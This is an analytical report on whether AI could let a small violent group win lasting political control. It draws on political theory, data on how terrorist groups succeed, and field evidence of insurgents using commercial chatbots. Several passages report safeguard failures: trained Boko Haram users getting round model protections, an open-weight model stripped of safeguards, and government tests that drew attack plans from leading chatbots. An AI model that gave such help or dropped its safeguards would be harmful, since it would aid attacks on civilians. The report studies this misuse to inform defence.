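# Whether AI capability lets a small violent group win lasting political control

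## What would count as lasting political control?

Political violence is the use or threat of force to change who governs or what a government does. For centuries, individuals and small groups have carried out assassinations, bombings, kidnappings and armed uprisings, nearly always against states with far more soldiers and money. Artificial intelligence has revived the old question of whether better tools could let a handful of such people replace a government as well as harm it.

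The worry is older than modern AI. Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, repeated forecasts that cheap biological weapons would let small groups upset the strategic balance, and that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, human soldiers still fight wars and no small group has upset the balance between the great powers. The forecasts could still come true, but their failure so far is a reason to ask what exactly a small group would have to achieve, and at which point a new tool would help it.

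### Outsiders and insiders

A small violent actor is an individual, or a group of up to a few hundred people, that uses violence for political ends. The size limit excludes armies, mass parties and large rebel movements, which already have many members. A group can start within the limit and grow past it, and much of the dispute is about whether it has to grow in order to rule.

Insiders hold an office or command in the state or in an AI company, and outsiders do not. Most writing on AI and political power is about insiders or rival states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers how automated armies might make coups more likely, lists a country's enemies, people at the companies that build the army, and people who already hold political power. It does not list a band of a few dozen militants with no office and no contracts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study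 of how AI companies use their own unreleased systems, imagines a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to a next-generation model and gradually turn it to their own ends. Writers call this kind of scenario an AI-enabled coup, meaning a seizure of state power in which advanced AI does work that once needed many human supporters.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that an outsider could also steal the system. But a thief would get the model without the executive's position, which matters a great deal. An officer who plots a coup already commands troops, knows the buildings and can give orders that sound lawful. An outsider has to gain these advantages or do without them, so evidence that AI would help an insider applies only partly to an outsider. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes people using AI to seize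 power from AI systems seizing power for themselves, which is a different subject with different evidence.

### Five outcomes

People who say that violence "works" can mean very different things. The least demanding outcome is damage, meaning deaths, destruction, or expense for the other side. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas, who governed nobody. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas uses this case in *A Theory of Irregular War I* to show how hard such fighters are to find.

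A concession is a policy change that a government makes under violent pressure while staying in office. In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut, and in February 1984 President Ronald Reagan ordered the marines out. The collapse of the Lebanese army that month also influenced the decision. Reagan stayed in office and won re-election in November.

An attacker can remove a leader without gaining political control. The anarchist Leon Czolgosz shot President William McKinley in September 1901, and McKinley died eight days later. Vice President Theodore Roosevelt took over under the ordinary rules of succession, and within two months the state had tried and executed Czolgosz.

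Seizure means taking control of the central government or of a territory. In September 1973 the Chilean military, itself part of the state, overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which uses the coup as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI, notes that Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 percent in 1970 to 44 percent six months before the coup. That growing support did not help him once the armed forces defected.

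Lasting control is the most demanding outcome, and Cuba is an example. Fidel Castro landed there in December 1956 with about eighty men. The dictator Fulgencio Batista fled at the start of 1959, Castro's government defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and Castro stayed in office for more than four decades. But by the time Batista fled, Castro's group had grown into an army with helpers across the country. The case therefore shows that eighty people can start such a movement, but it provides much less evidence about whether a group that small can rule.

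### Five years and one serious challenge

This report counts political control as lasting if it continues for at least five years and survives an organised attempt to end it. The five-year threshold is a convention with no special basis in political science. By then, the shock of the takeover has worn off, and the new rulers have had to pay their soldiers, collect taxes and settle disputes among themselves several times. A threshold of three or ten years would change the classification of some borderline cases but not the clear ones.

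Time alone would be a poor test because, as Arendt points out in *On Violence* (1969), "utterly impotent regimes" have survived for long periods when nobody tested them or when they were lucky enough to avoid a war. The measure therefore also requires that control survive a challenge. The jihadist group Islamic State seized territory and taxed the people in it, but it fails both parts of the measure. It took the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014 and lost it to an Iraqi-led offensive in July 2017.

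The first Taliban government in Afghanistan is harder to classify. It took Kabul in September 1996, held off its Afghan rivals for five years, and fell in November 2001, weeks after the United States began bombing. It narrowly meets the working measure, which sets a low bar and does not require control to be permanent.

Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs set a far higher bar in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They reserve the term for cases in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower a majority of people, in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". They have in mind a world in which a ruler no longer needs generals, officials or workers. That definition suits the worst case, but no historical regime can be shown to have met it. Comparing AI scenarios with the historical record therefore requires a lower bar, such as five years and one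 challenge.

### Force and obedience

Seizing power and keeping it are different tasks, even if the same guns are available for both. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asks why the many submit so easily to the few when the many are always stronger. He concludes that rulers have nothing to support them except opinion. Part of this is opinion of interest, the sense that government brings a general advantage and that no government that could easily replace it would do better. The rest is opinion of right, the belief that certain people are entitled to rule and that owners are entitled to their property.

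Hume thought that a ruler's power rests first on opinion and only second on fear. A tyrant can personally hurt only the people within reach. To frighten a country, the tyrant needs others to carry out the threats, and they must have their own reason for doing so. An emperor might drive harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead the palace guard "like men, by their opinion". In *Of the Original Contract* Hume disputed the theory that all government rests on a promise by the governed, and held that most governments had begun in conquest or usurpation. On this view, violence can found a state, provided that opinion later supports it.

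The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A regime is legitimate in this sense when its subjects, or the people who enforce its rules, believe they ought to obey it, whether or not they are right. Weber traced this belief to tradition, to devotion to an exceptional leader, or to respect for legal rules. He wrote that much obedience in practice comes from fear and hope, and that the fear of losing pay and honour binds officials and soldiers to the ruler.

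In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, however, Weber (1922) judged that a regime is relatively unstable when only material advantage holds its staff together, which is why rulers normally also cultivate a belief in their right to rule. He conceded that where the subjects are helpless and the guards share the ruler's interests, a ruler can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards the population, but still cannot ignore the tie to the guards.

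Arendt went further than either of them, partly by changing the vocabulary. For Weber, power is the probability of getting one's way despite resistance, so a robber with a gun has some. Arendt calls that violence and keeps the word "power" for people's ability to act together, which belongs to a group and vanishes when the group breaks up. Power in her sense depends on how many people act together, whereas violence depends on implements. She accepts that a gun produces instant obedience, and she thought that Gandhi's nonviolent movement would have ended in massacre had it faced Stalin or Hitler. Violence can always destroy power, in her view, but is "utterly incapable of creating" it.

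Some of that claim is true by definition. If power just means willing cooperation, coercion cannot produce it, but a reader who prefers Weber's definition need not accept this. *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, a scholarly defence of her distinction, also presents it as conceptual. Arendt's factual claim is more useful. She held that no government has ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and a network of informers. In her account, terror is the best safeguard against insurrection but slowly paralyses the country, and she did not claim that violent regimes are brief. Stalin's rule lasted far longer than the five-year measure requires.

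She allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which could remove the human factor and let one person with a push button destroy anyone at will. They would also undo Hume's argument, which assumes that a single person's force does not reach far. Whether AI could replace the people a ruler depends on is a separate question.

Many political scientists doubt that belief matters as much as these writers supposed, even with human soldiers. Jean Blondel observes that many political systems last without visible acceptance by the population. Kalyvas argues that people often collaborate with an armed group simply because they have no alternative, and that observers mistake this for legitimacy. He gives the example of Hiep Hoa, a Vietnamese village where a farmer could attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The communists reported that 90 percent of the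 villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, almost all for anti-communists. The farmers did obey, but we can infer almost nothing from that about what they believed.

In the companion chapter, *A Theory of Irregular War II*, Kalyvas holds that military resources generally outweigh people's earlier loyalties in deciding who controls a place, and that control then brings collaboration. If this is right, a group with enough force does not need people to like it or believe what it says. But Kalyvas adds that full and permanent control of a country at civil war takes enormous resources, which armed groups typically lack. They have to make up the difference by punishing selectively, and in practice they need informers to tell them who has defected.

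Other critics question the concept of legitimacy itself. Marquez (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* that the word obscures several different mechanisms of obedience and explains little unless the mechanism at work is specified. In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) keeps legitimation as one support of autocratic rule, alongside repression and co-optation (buying off potential rivals).

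The sceptics argue persuasively that conquered people often obey rulers they detest for years. They are much less persuasive about enforcers, and here the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because repression and co-optation both take staff. Somebody has to watch the road, collect the tax and stay loyal when a rival offers more money. A group of fifty does not have enough people to do that in a town of any size, let alone a country.

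### The arithmetic of four steps

For an outsider, durable control requires four things in sequence. The group must mount a serious attack, the government must fall, the group must become its successor, and it must then keep power. The overall chance is the product of four separate chances:

P(durable control) = P(attack) × P(government falls | attack) × P(group succeeds it | fall) × P(group keeps power | succession)

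The vertical bar means "given that", so each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances are 0.1 for the attack, 0.1 for the fall, 0.1 for the succession and 0.2 for keeping power. Their product is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If AI made the attack certain to succeed and changed nothing else, the product would rise tenfold to 0.002, or one in 500. Further improvements in attacking could not raise it any higher. A smaller gain at all four steps would have a larger effect, since doubling every chance gives 0.0032, or about one in 310.

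Small chances add up if many groups try. With 500 groups acting independently, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from about 10 percent to about 63 percent if the attack itself were certain to work. Real attempts are not independent, because governments learn from each attack and tighten their defences, so the true increase would be smaller, though not zero.

The later steps, the government's fall and the succession, also depend on different things from the attack. Arendt observes that a government's overwhelming superiority in weapons becomes worthless once its soldiers stop obeying. The chance that a government falls therefore depends heavily on the loyalty of its forces, which a more destructive attack may weaken or strengthen. Even if the government falls, the attackers still have to take its place. In May 1968 a student revolt in France set off a breakdown of the political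 system that astonished the students themselves, but none of them was ready to take over, and President Charles de Gaulle stayed in power after securing the army's support. Insiders have better odds at both steps. In Chile, the attackers already commanded the armed forces, so the attack, the fall and the succession were close to a single event.

A finding that AI makes a small group better at attacking concerns only one of four probabilities. For an outside group, the answer also depends on whether AI raises the chances that the government gives way, that the attackers rather than someone else replace it, and that they are still in charge five years later.

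## What does AI give small violent groups today?

The most detailed evidence comes from northeast Nigeria, where the jihadist movement Boko Haram has fought the government for 17 years. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a 93-page study of how the movement uses commercial AI models. Most researchers had previously relied on what extremists post online, where propaganda is easiest to find. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports that she had worked on the movement for almost a decade and still needed time to win their trust.

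### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), which does not. Both rule civilians in parts of the region, and both have far more fighters than this report's limit of a few hundred people for a small violent actor. Juelich's study therefore shows what AI does for an established insurgency, and its findings may not apply to a group of fifty.

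Former members of both factions said their groups used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said the groups asked these systems for help before attacks with planning, logistics, explosives, and using and repairing captured weapons. Commanders also sought tactical advice during the fighting and reviewed what had gone wrong afterwards. The groups also asked about secrecy and adapting commercial drones. Trained users sometimes got round developers' safeguards against this kind of help.

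Ordinary fighters generally could not use the AI tools. They passed questions to commanders or to a specialist unit, which put them to the AI and sent back the answers. These units had between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, though a former JAS commander quoted in NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI* described one with 23 members who worked in a solar-powered room. The units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers, and they also managed paid subscriptions and trained senior commanders. Leaders limited access to trusted operators to oversee how the AI was used, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

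Much of the groups' skill with AI came from abroad. From about 2023, operatives linked to Islamic State travelled to ISWAP's camps to teach selected commanders, and supplied laptops and accounts. Between 30 and 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session. JAS received training through other jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks armed groups are passing on knowledge of AI through the same channels they have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics.

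The factions fitted AI into an existing chain of command and assigned staff and money to it. A unit of 23 would take up nearly half of a group of fifty. A small group could do without such a unit, since one member with a phone can ask the same chatbot the same question. But it would lack the engineers who can tell good answers from bad ones and the foreign trainers who help when the chatbot doesn't.

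AI gives a specialist unit one clear advantage, which is that the unit loses less of its skill when an expert dies. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, write that Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed. An AI model can preserve what an engineer might have written in a manual. But Broekaert and Clarke also draw on research by Brian Jackson and Michael Kenney, who hold that practical experience matters at least as much as written knowledge, and a chatbot does not supply that experience.

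Former members were enthusiastic about the results, reporting more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. One said that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and that it had learned from AI that "it sometimes makes sense to only send 20". This is the study's most relevant claim for small groups, because it suggests that AI can reduce the number of people an attack requires. But those 20 fighters belonged to a large organisation with reserves to replace the dead and hold any ground they took. Small, well-coordinated units are also an old military idea, which the commanders could have learned from a book or a defector.

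Juelich recorded former members' belief that AI had made them more effective. She did not measure uplift, meaning what AI adds to a person's or group's ability beyond what they could do without it, and she did not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times reviewed the full report in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. Its main criticism is that the study contains no platform records or forensic evidence and that Juelich could not independently corroborate several of the claims.

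According to a bolder passage of the report, quoted by ASIS International, parallel improvements allow complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This compares many improvements with one, but measuring uplift requires comparing attacks planned with AI to similar attacks planned without it. Interviews cannot provide that comparison.

Defectors may exaggerate, either to interest an interviewer or because they absorbed their commanders' enthusiasm. But members of two enemy factions described similar units and uses, so they probably did not invent the whole account. The companies dispute parts of it. The Croatian news site tportal reports, in *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, that Google reviewed the findings and concluded that Gemini's answers had not been specific enough to enable real misuse, and that Meta said the research mostly concerned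 older versions of its models. Most of the use in the study dates from 2024.

Nigeria's battlefield record doesn't show whether AI has helped ISWAP either. Samuel (2025), in *Unseen advances, quiet offensives*, found that ISWAP overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025, after a period of relative decline. It had been using AI for about two years by then. But the report also covers the limits of Nigeria's military response, and either better advice from AI or a weaker opponent could explain the increase.

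### Plots, tests and a rocket

Outside Nigeria, most of what researchers know comes from court papers and police investigations. Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber keep a database of plots and attacks whose planners used AI. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025), they report a "notable rise" that year. They found people using AI to learn, to make images of a planned attack, and to refine a plan through step-by-step conversation.

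A rise in recorded AI-assisted plots is difficult to interpret. People, including violent ones, now ask chatbots many things they used to ask a search engine, so a database of such plots would grow even if AI had no effect on violence. The rise also has to be compared with the total number of attacks and plots. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025 in the United States alone. That was 27 percent more than in 2024, and deaths rose from about 12 to 50. The total covers grievance-based violence as well as recognised extremist movements, and most possible causes of the increase have nothing to do with chatbots.

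Individual cases show how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution. In April 2025 police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old admirer of Islamic State on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Investigators found chat logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. After a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, Indian investigators alleged that the main accused had learned about weapons from ChatGPT and YouTube. If YouTube would have been enough, the chatbot did little more than save time, but it may have mattered a good deal if the accused needed answers to follow-up questions. Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, is worried about the second possibility. He told the broadcaster DW, in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), that having "a bomb-making coach"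 is different from finding a bomb-making manual.

For its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, Hadley's organisation sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorism cases to 27 models. Its researchers judged 32 percent of the answers usable, and the models refused outright 57 percent of the time. Refusal rates ranged from about 80 percent for explosives to about a third for some other weapons.

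The differences between models were large. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* gives safety scores of 98 out of 100 for Claude, 90 for Gemini, 86 for ChatGPT and 83 for Grok, although the testers used a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer versions of the others. The lowest score went to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Somebody had removed its safeguards, and it answered every request. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or improve their copies as it could a chatbot on its own servers.

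In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, published tests in which its investigators obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These included plans for mass-casualty bombings in American cities and for strikes on the electrical grid. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites the result as a sign that the US government is slowly recognising the risk.

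These tests show that the safeguards of leading companies still sometimes fail. They are much weaker evidence that AI helps people carry out attacks, because an investigator who receives a plan does not then have to recruit people, obtain materials, avoid the police and keep calm on the day. Yuri Neves of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, asks whether the AI gives people anything they could not have found elsewhere, and whether that "qualitatively" makes a difference. The share of usable answers and the existence of a viable plan do not settle either question.

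Juelich also mentions that the Houthis, who have held Yemen's capital since 2014, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. She suggests that they chose it over a human software engineer because AI offers accuracy in work where trial and error can be deadly. If so, the tool did the work of a scarce specialist, a greater contribution than answering questions. It is unclear from the report how well the software worked, and the Houthis still needed people to build and launch the rocket. They also command an army and collect taxes, so they are much more like a government than a small violent group.

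### Adoption and effect

In the summer of 2025 Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, judged that the threat from generative AI remained "purely theoretical" without further evidence of its use. He expected any gains to be gradual and to help lone attackers more than organised groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, published that September by the analyst David Wells, tries to explain why terrorists had taken up the technology relatively slowly.

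Juelich's interviewees said ISWAP had already been training commanders for about two years. The heaviest documented use of AI is also by an organised group, the opposite of what Hall expected. Juelich concludes that governments and researchers have significantly underestimated terrorists' adoption of AI. Her evidence is better for Boko Haram than for other groups. She infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, since the network shares its technical skills, and calls for fieldwork on other groups to test this.

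Public material can badly misrepresent what a network is doing in private. In June 2025 Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared in its magazine that learning AI was a religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted this. Broekaert and Clarke found the magazine's AI advice shallow. For example, it suggested asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as selling modest fashion. At about the same time, Islamic State trainers were giving practical lessons in Nigeria, so a reader who judged the group by the magazine would have underestimated its abilities.

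Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect terrorist groups' gains from AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers. Their brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), describes terrorist groups as conservative organisations that work under pressure and cannot risk experiments. A new weapon that fails wastes money, embarrasses the group and may expose it to the police. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, because they work. Groups usually take up a technology after it has become cheap and common. Byman and Subrahmanian think AI may make planning more efficient but does not replace trust, money, experience and organisation.

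Broekaert and Clarke dispute the common assumption that militants almost always move faster than the security services. In their account, adoption begins with flawed experiments and leads through repeated attempts to a breakthrough. The authorities then respond, and each side adapts to the other. On this view, a group whose first uses are clumsy may still improve, but a breakthrough does not give it a lasting lead. They judge that AI makes the worst cases more severe and the likelier ones only moderately so, though they add that small gains in efficiency can compound.

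The two camps disagree less about AI's effects than about its adoption. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" that is less likely to produce new types of attack, and Juelich herself found Boko Haram's use conventional. But she thinks incremental gains can add up to a capability a group lacked before. Her example is arming drones, in which former members say AI played an important role. Byman and Subrahmanian mostly expect groups to carry out the same attacks somewhat better. Comparing plots that used AI with similar plots that didn't, or examining AI companies' records of what these groups asked and received, would help show which view is right.

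The modest estimate is uncertain partly because it relies on experience with older models. Juelich cites work by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities and found that on some military and intelligence tasks models could do what once "only a set of scarce, highly-trained human experts could do". The companies reply that their safeguards have also improved since 2024. Those safeguards protect against misuse of the models the companies host, but much less against misuse of open-weight models, which Broekaert and Clarke consider weaker than the leading commercial systems but good enough for many of the tasks militants care about.

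### How AI could change expected harm

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) splits the expected harm from terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of a successful attack, and these claims can be sorted the same way. If the three multiply, small gains in each compound, as they do along the four steps to lasting control. In an imaginary region with 100 attempts a year, where a fifth succeed and each successful attack kills five people on average, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Raising each of the three figures by 20 percent would bring it to about 173.

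Most of the evidence so far concerns the success rate of attacks, which is what help with planning, equipment and secrecy affects. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says future AI could make bomb plotters more skilled and harder to detect, for instance by reducing their need to contact other people for support. Avoiding detection this way matters especially for small groups, because any extra contact may be an informer. Many attacks also fail because the attackers are frightened, inexperienced or disorganised, as Byman and Subrahmanian point out, and good advice does little to reduce fear.

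Evidence that AI increases the number of attempts is much weaker. Emily Klein, a researcher at Moonshot, told DW that there "isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causally creating more terrorists". She thinks chatbots can speed up a person's existing move toward violence by confirming their grievances and encouraging beliefs they already hold. Broekaert and Clarke find little sign so far that AI-made propaganda has brought in more recruits, although they warn that a few new supporters can be enough for an attack. Rueben Dass of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore expects many more attacks to involve AI, but does not expect AI to cause many more attacks.

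Former Boko Haram members credited AI with larger explosions. The more serious fear is that it could help someone use a biological or chemical weapon. Kempkey and colleagues accept that AI appears to be making the knowledge needed for catastrophic terrorism easier to get, but lack of knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, a capable organisation and the desire to kill on a mass scale. Kempkey and colleagues argue that war can reduce some of these obstacles, because skills spread out of conflict zones and fighting leaves behind more radicalised people with operational experience.

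A group that depends on local people for recruits and supplies has a reason to avoid indiscriminate slaughter, which would alienate them. This incentive is imperfect, since some of Juelich's interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons. Byman and Subrahmanian see a greater danger in cults and in individuals who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with many scientists and engineers that sought biological weapons. Such people are the most likely to use AI for the most destructive purposes, but they are among the least likely to govern afterwards. The largest possible increase in the severity of attacks would therefore do little for a group that wants to rule.

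### What police and intelligence services gain

Governments can use the same technology, and they have more data and staff. Byman and Subrahmanian list tools that flag suspicious purchases and unusual travel, and tools that transcribe and translate phone calls, then assign a threat score. Similar systems can look for posts that recruit or glorify violence, and track vehicles from drones and satellites. Computer scientists have trained models on nine years of monthly records of Boko Haram's activity to predict which kinds of attack it would carry out. Such forecasts can help a government decide where to send troops, but they are of little use if the army cannot act on them, and Boko Haram's insurgency has continued.

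The clearest gain so far has gone to investigators, because a person who consults a commercial chatbot leaves a record on a company's servers. The Vienna investigators had the suspect's chat logs, and an expert told the British parliament in late 2025 that court filings increasingly include such logs. They can provide evidence that a human accomplice might withhold.

Chat records help the police only if someone reads them and acts. In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. Broekaert and Clarke write that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations beforehand and failed to act on them appropriately, and the province has said it will sue the company. On an Islamic State chat server, one supporter recommended models that run on a person's own computer because they would not send questions to companies that "may report you to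 the feds". If more plotters follow that advice, the police will lose much of this source of evidence.

Screening a population for terrorists burdens everyone else partly because terrorists are so rare that even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people. In a country of 10 million with 100 people planning attacks, a tool more accurate than any real one might catch 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flag one percent of everyone else. It would find 99 plotters and flag about 100,000 innocent people, roughly a thousand for each plotter. Investigators could narrow the list with other evidence, but each step would mean looking further into the lives of people who had done nothing.

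Byman and Subrahmanian add that officials may trust a machine's score even when the evidence behind it is weak, and that a badly designed system can amplify discrimination. Governments may also apply a lower standard of evidence to foreigners at the border than to citizens under criminal investigation. Byman and Subrahmanian recommend independent audits and judicial review. They fear that surveillance built against terrorists could be expanded to monitor political opponents, and they rank the misuse of AI in the name of counterterrorism among the greatest long-term dangers.

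That danger comes from people who already hold office. Outsiders trying to overthrow a government face better surveillance, which insiders would control once they took over. Wealthy states with large intelligence services can probably make more use of these tools than Nigeria can, and an armed group will have its best opportunities where the state is already weak.

The evidence bears mainly on damage, the least demanding of the five outcomes. AI has helped armed people plan, maintain weapons and probably kill somewhat more efficiently. It may also help an attacker who wants to kill a leader, since targeted violence relies on the same planning and secrecy, though none of the documented cases involves a successful assassination. No one has shown that AI helped a group extract a concession. ISWAP's capture of military bases comes closest to seizure, but ISWAP is a large insurgency and AI's share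 in those victories is unknown. There is almost no evidence on lasting control. The uses that HSToday lists from Juelich's study are weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and the review of past attacks, and a group that wanted to rule for five years would need help with very different tasks.

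## How often has violence won a group its political aims?

Published estimates of how often terrorist groups succeed run from about 4 percent to more than half. Much of the gap comes from which groups researchers counted and how much a government had to give up before they called a group successful.

In this research, terrorism usually means attacking civilians to pressure a government. Researchers distinguish a group's combat effectiveness, the damage it does, from its strategic effectiveness, how far it achieves its political aims. The evidence from Boko Haram's AI units concerns combat effectiveness.

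### Forty-two aims

The political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) says his *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* was the first study to measure political success across a sample of terrorist groups. He identified 42 aims from the stated objectives of the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, had three: to expel foreign peacekeepers from Lebanon, to expel Israel from Lebanon, and to destroy Israel.

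Abrahms graded each aim on a four-step scale: total success, partial success, limited success and no success. Total success meant the group got everything it wanted, and no success meant it made no visible progress. He counted total and partial successes as successes, and limited ones as neither success nor failure. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, scored a partial success because they had controlled areas of the north and east since 1990. Al-Qaida's campaign to drive the United States out of the Persian Gulf scored a limited success.

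Three of the 42 aims, or 7 percent, counted as successes. Two were withdrawals that Hezbollah forced, and the third was the Tamil Tigers' territory, which the Sri Lankan army retook in 2009. Counting the four limited successes as well would raise the rate to 17 percent. Abrahms was also generous in crediting terrorism with every success, even where a peace process may have helped, and in not marking groups down for provoking a damaging response. For comparison, he cites a leading study that found economic sanctions, widely considered a weak tool, worked 34 percent of the time.

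The choice of groups probably lowered the success rate. Every group on the list was still active after 2001, so a movement that had won and disarmed before then could not appear. Abrahms used the list to avoid a sample full of famous winners, but it may have left out too many successful groups.

He also recorded the type of each aim and whether the group mostly attacked civilians or mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets. Sorting his 42 aims by both gives these successes:

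| Type of aim | Mostly military or diplomatic targets | Mostly civilian targets |
|---|---|---|
| Win territory or expel a foreign army | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Change a country's political system, or destroy it | 0 of 7 | 0 of 18 |
| Other, such as ending an alliance | 0 of 2 | 0 of 7 |

Abrahms's main result is that groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28 aims, while the other groups achieved three of 14. If the choice of target made no difference, all three successes would fall among those 14 aims by chance about 3 percent of the time. But Hezbollah achieved two of the three, and counting successful groups instead of successful aims raises that chance to nearly 10 percent. The pattern suggests that the choice of target matters, but 28 groups are too few to establish it.

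The middle row is more relevant to a group that wants to rule. No group achieved any of those 25 aims, though three made limited progress. Attacking soldiers instead of civilians did not help. All three successes were among the other aims and concerned territory.

### How 648 groups ended

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a study for the American research organisation RAND, avoids some of these problems by using a broader sample of 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. By the end of the period, 244 were still active and 136 had splintered, with their members fighting on in other groups. The other 268 had ended and mostly given up terrorism. Of these, 27 achieved their aims, 114 joined the political process, police and intelligence services broke up 107, and military force defeated 20.

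The groups that won therefore make up 10 percent of the 268, about 7 percent of all the groups that ended (including those that splintered), and about 4 percent of the full 648. All three denominators are valid, but using the last one counts groups that were still fighting as failures.

The 27 victories include some that the groups did little to bring about. Jones and Libicki mention groups that fought for an independent Armenia and disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed for reasons unrelated to their violence. They judge that in most cases terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome. But some of the 114 groups that entered politics gained a good deal. The Mozambican rebel movement RENAMO signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in parliament two years later. The same category includes French activists who briefly turned to violence over the war in Afghanistan and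 then stopped, so it mixes groups that won real concessions with groups that gave up.

Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Nearly two-thirds of all the groups had fewer than 100 members, well within this report's limit for a small violent actor. Policing worked well against groups with fewer than 1,000 members but rarely ended larger ones.

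A group's peak size explained 32 percent of the variation in outcomes. Adding every other factor the researchers measured, including ideology and the country's wealth, raised this only to 34 percent. But size may be partly a result of success. A group that survives has more time to recruit, and people may prefer to join a group that looks likely to win.

No group that wanted a social revolution or an empire spanning several countries achieved it, and none of the 45 religious groups that ended had achieved its aims. Jones and Libicki attribute this mainly to the breadth of the groups' goals, because groups with narrower goals succeeded more often in their data. They therefore doubt Abrahms's view that success depends mainly on the choice of target.

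### How attacks harden opinion

Abrahms explains his result with correspondent inference theory, which the psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. People tend to judge what someone wanted by what the action caused. A boy who notices that the room is quieter after his mother closes the door assumes that she wanted quiet. Similarly, people who see their neighbours killed in a bombing assume that the bombers want to destroy their society, whatever demands the group has published. A government that believes this has little reason to make a deal, because it expects the killing to continue anyway.

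His clearest example is Russia. During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, about 70 percent of Russians opposed the fighting, and the agreement that ended it in August 1996 gave Chechnya effective self-rule. In September 1999 bombs in three apartment buildings killed 229 civilians. Polls afterwards found that only 15 percent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. During the first war, Russians had preferred an independent Chechnya to more fighting by two to one, but the ratio reversed after the bombings. Six months later, 73 percent supported the army's advance into Chechnya and 19 percent wanted negotiations.

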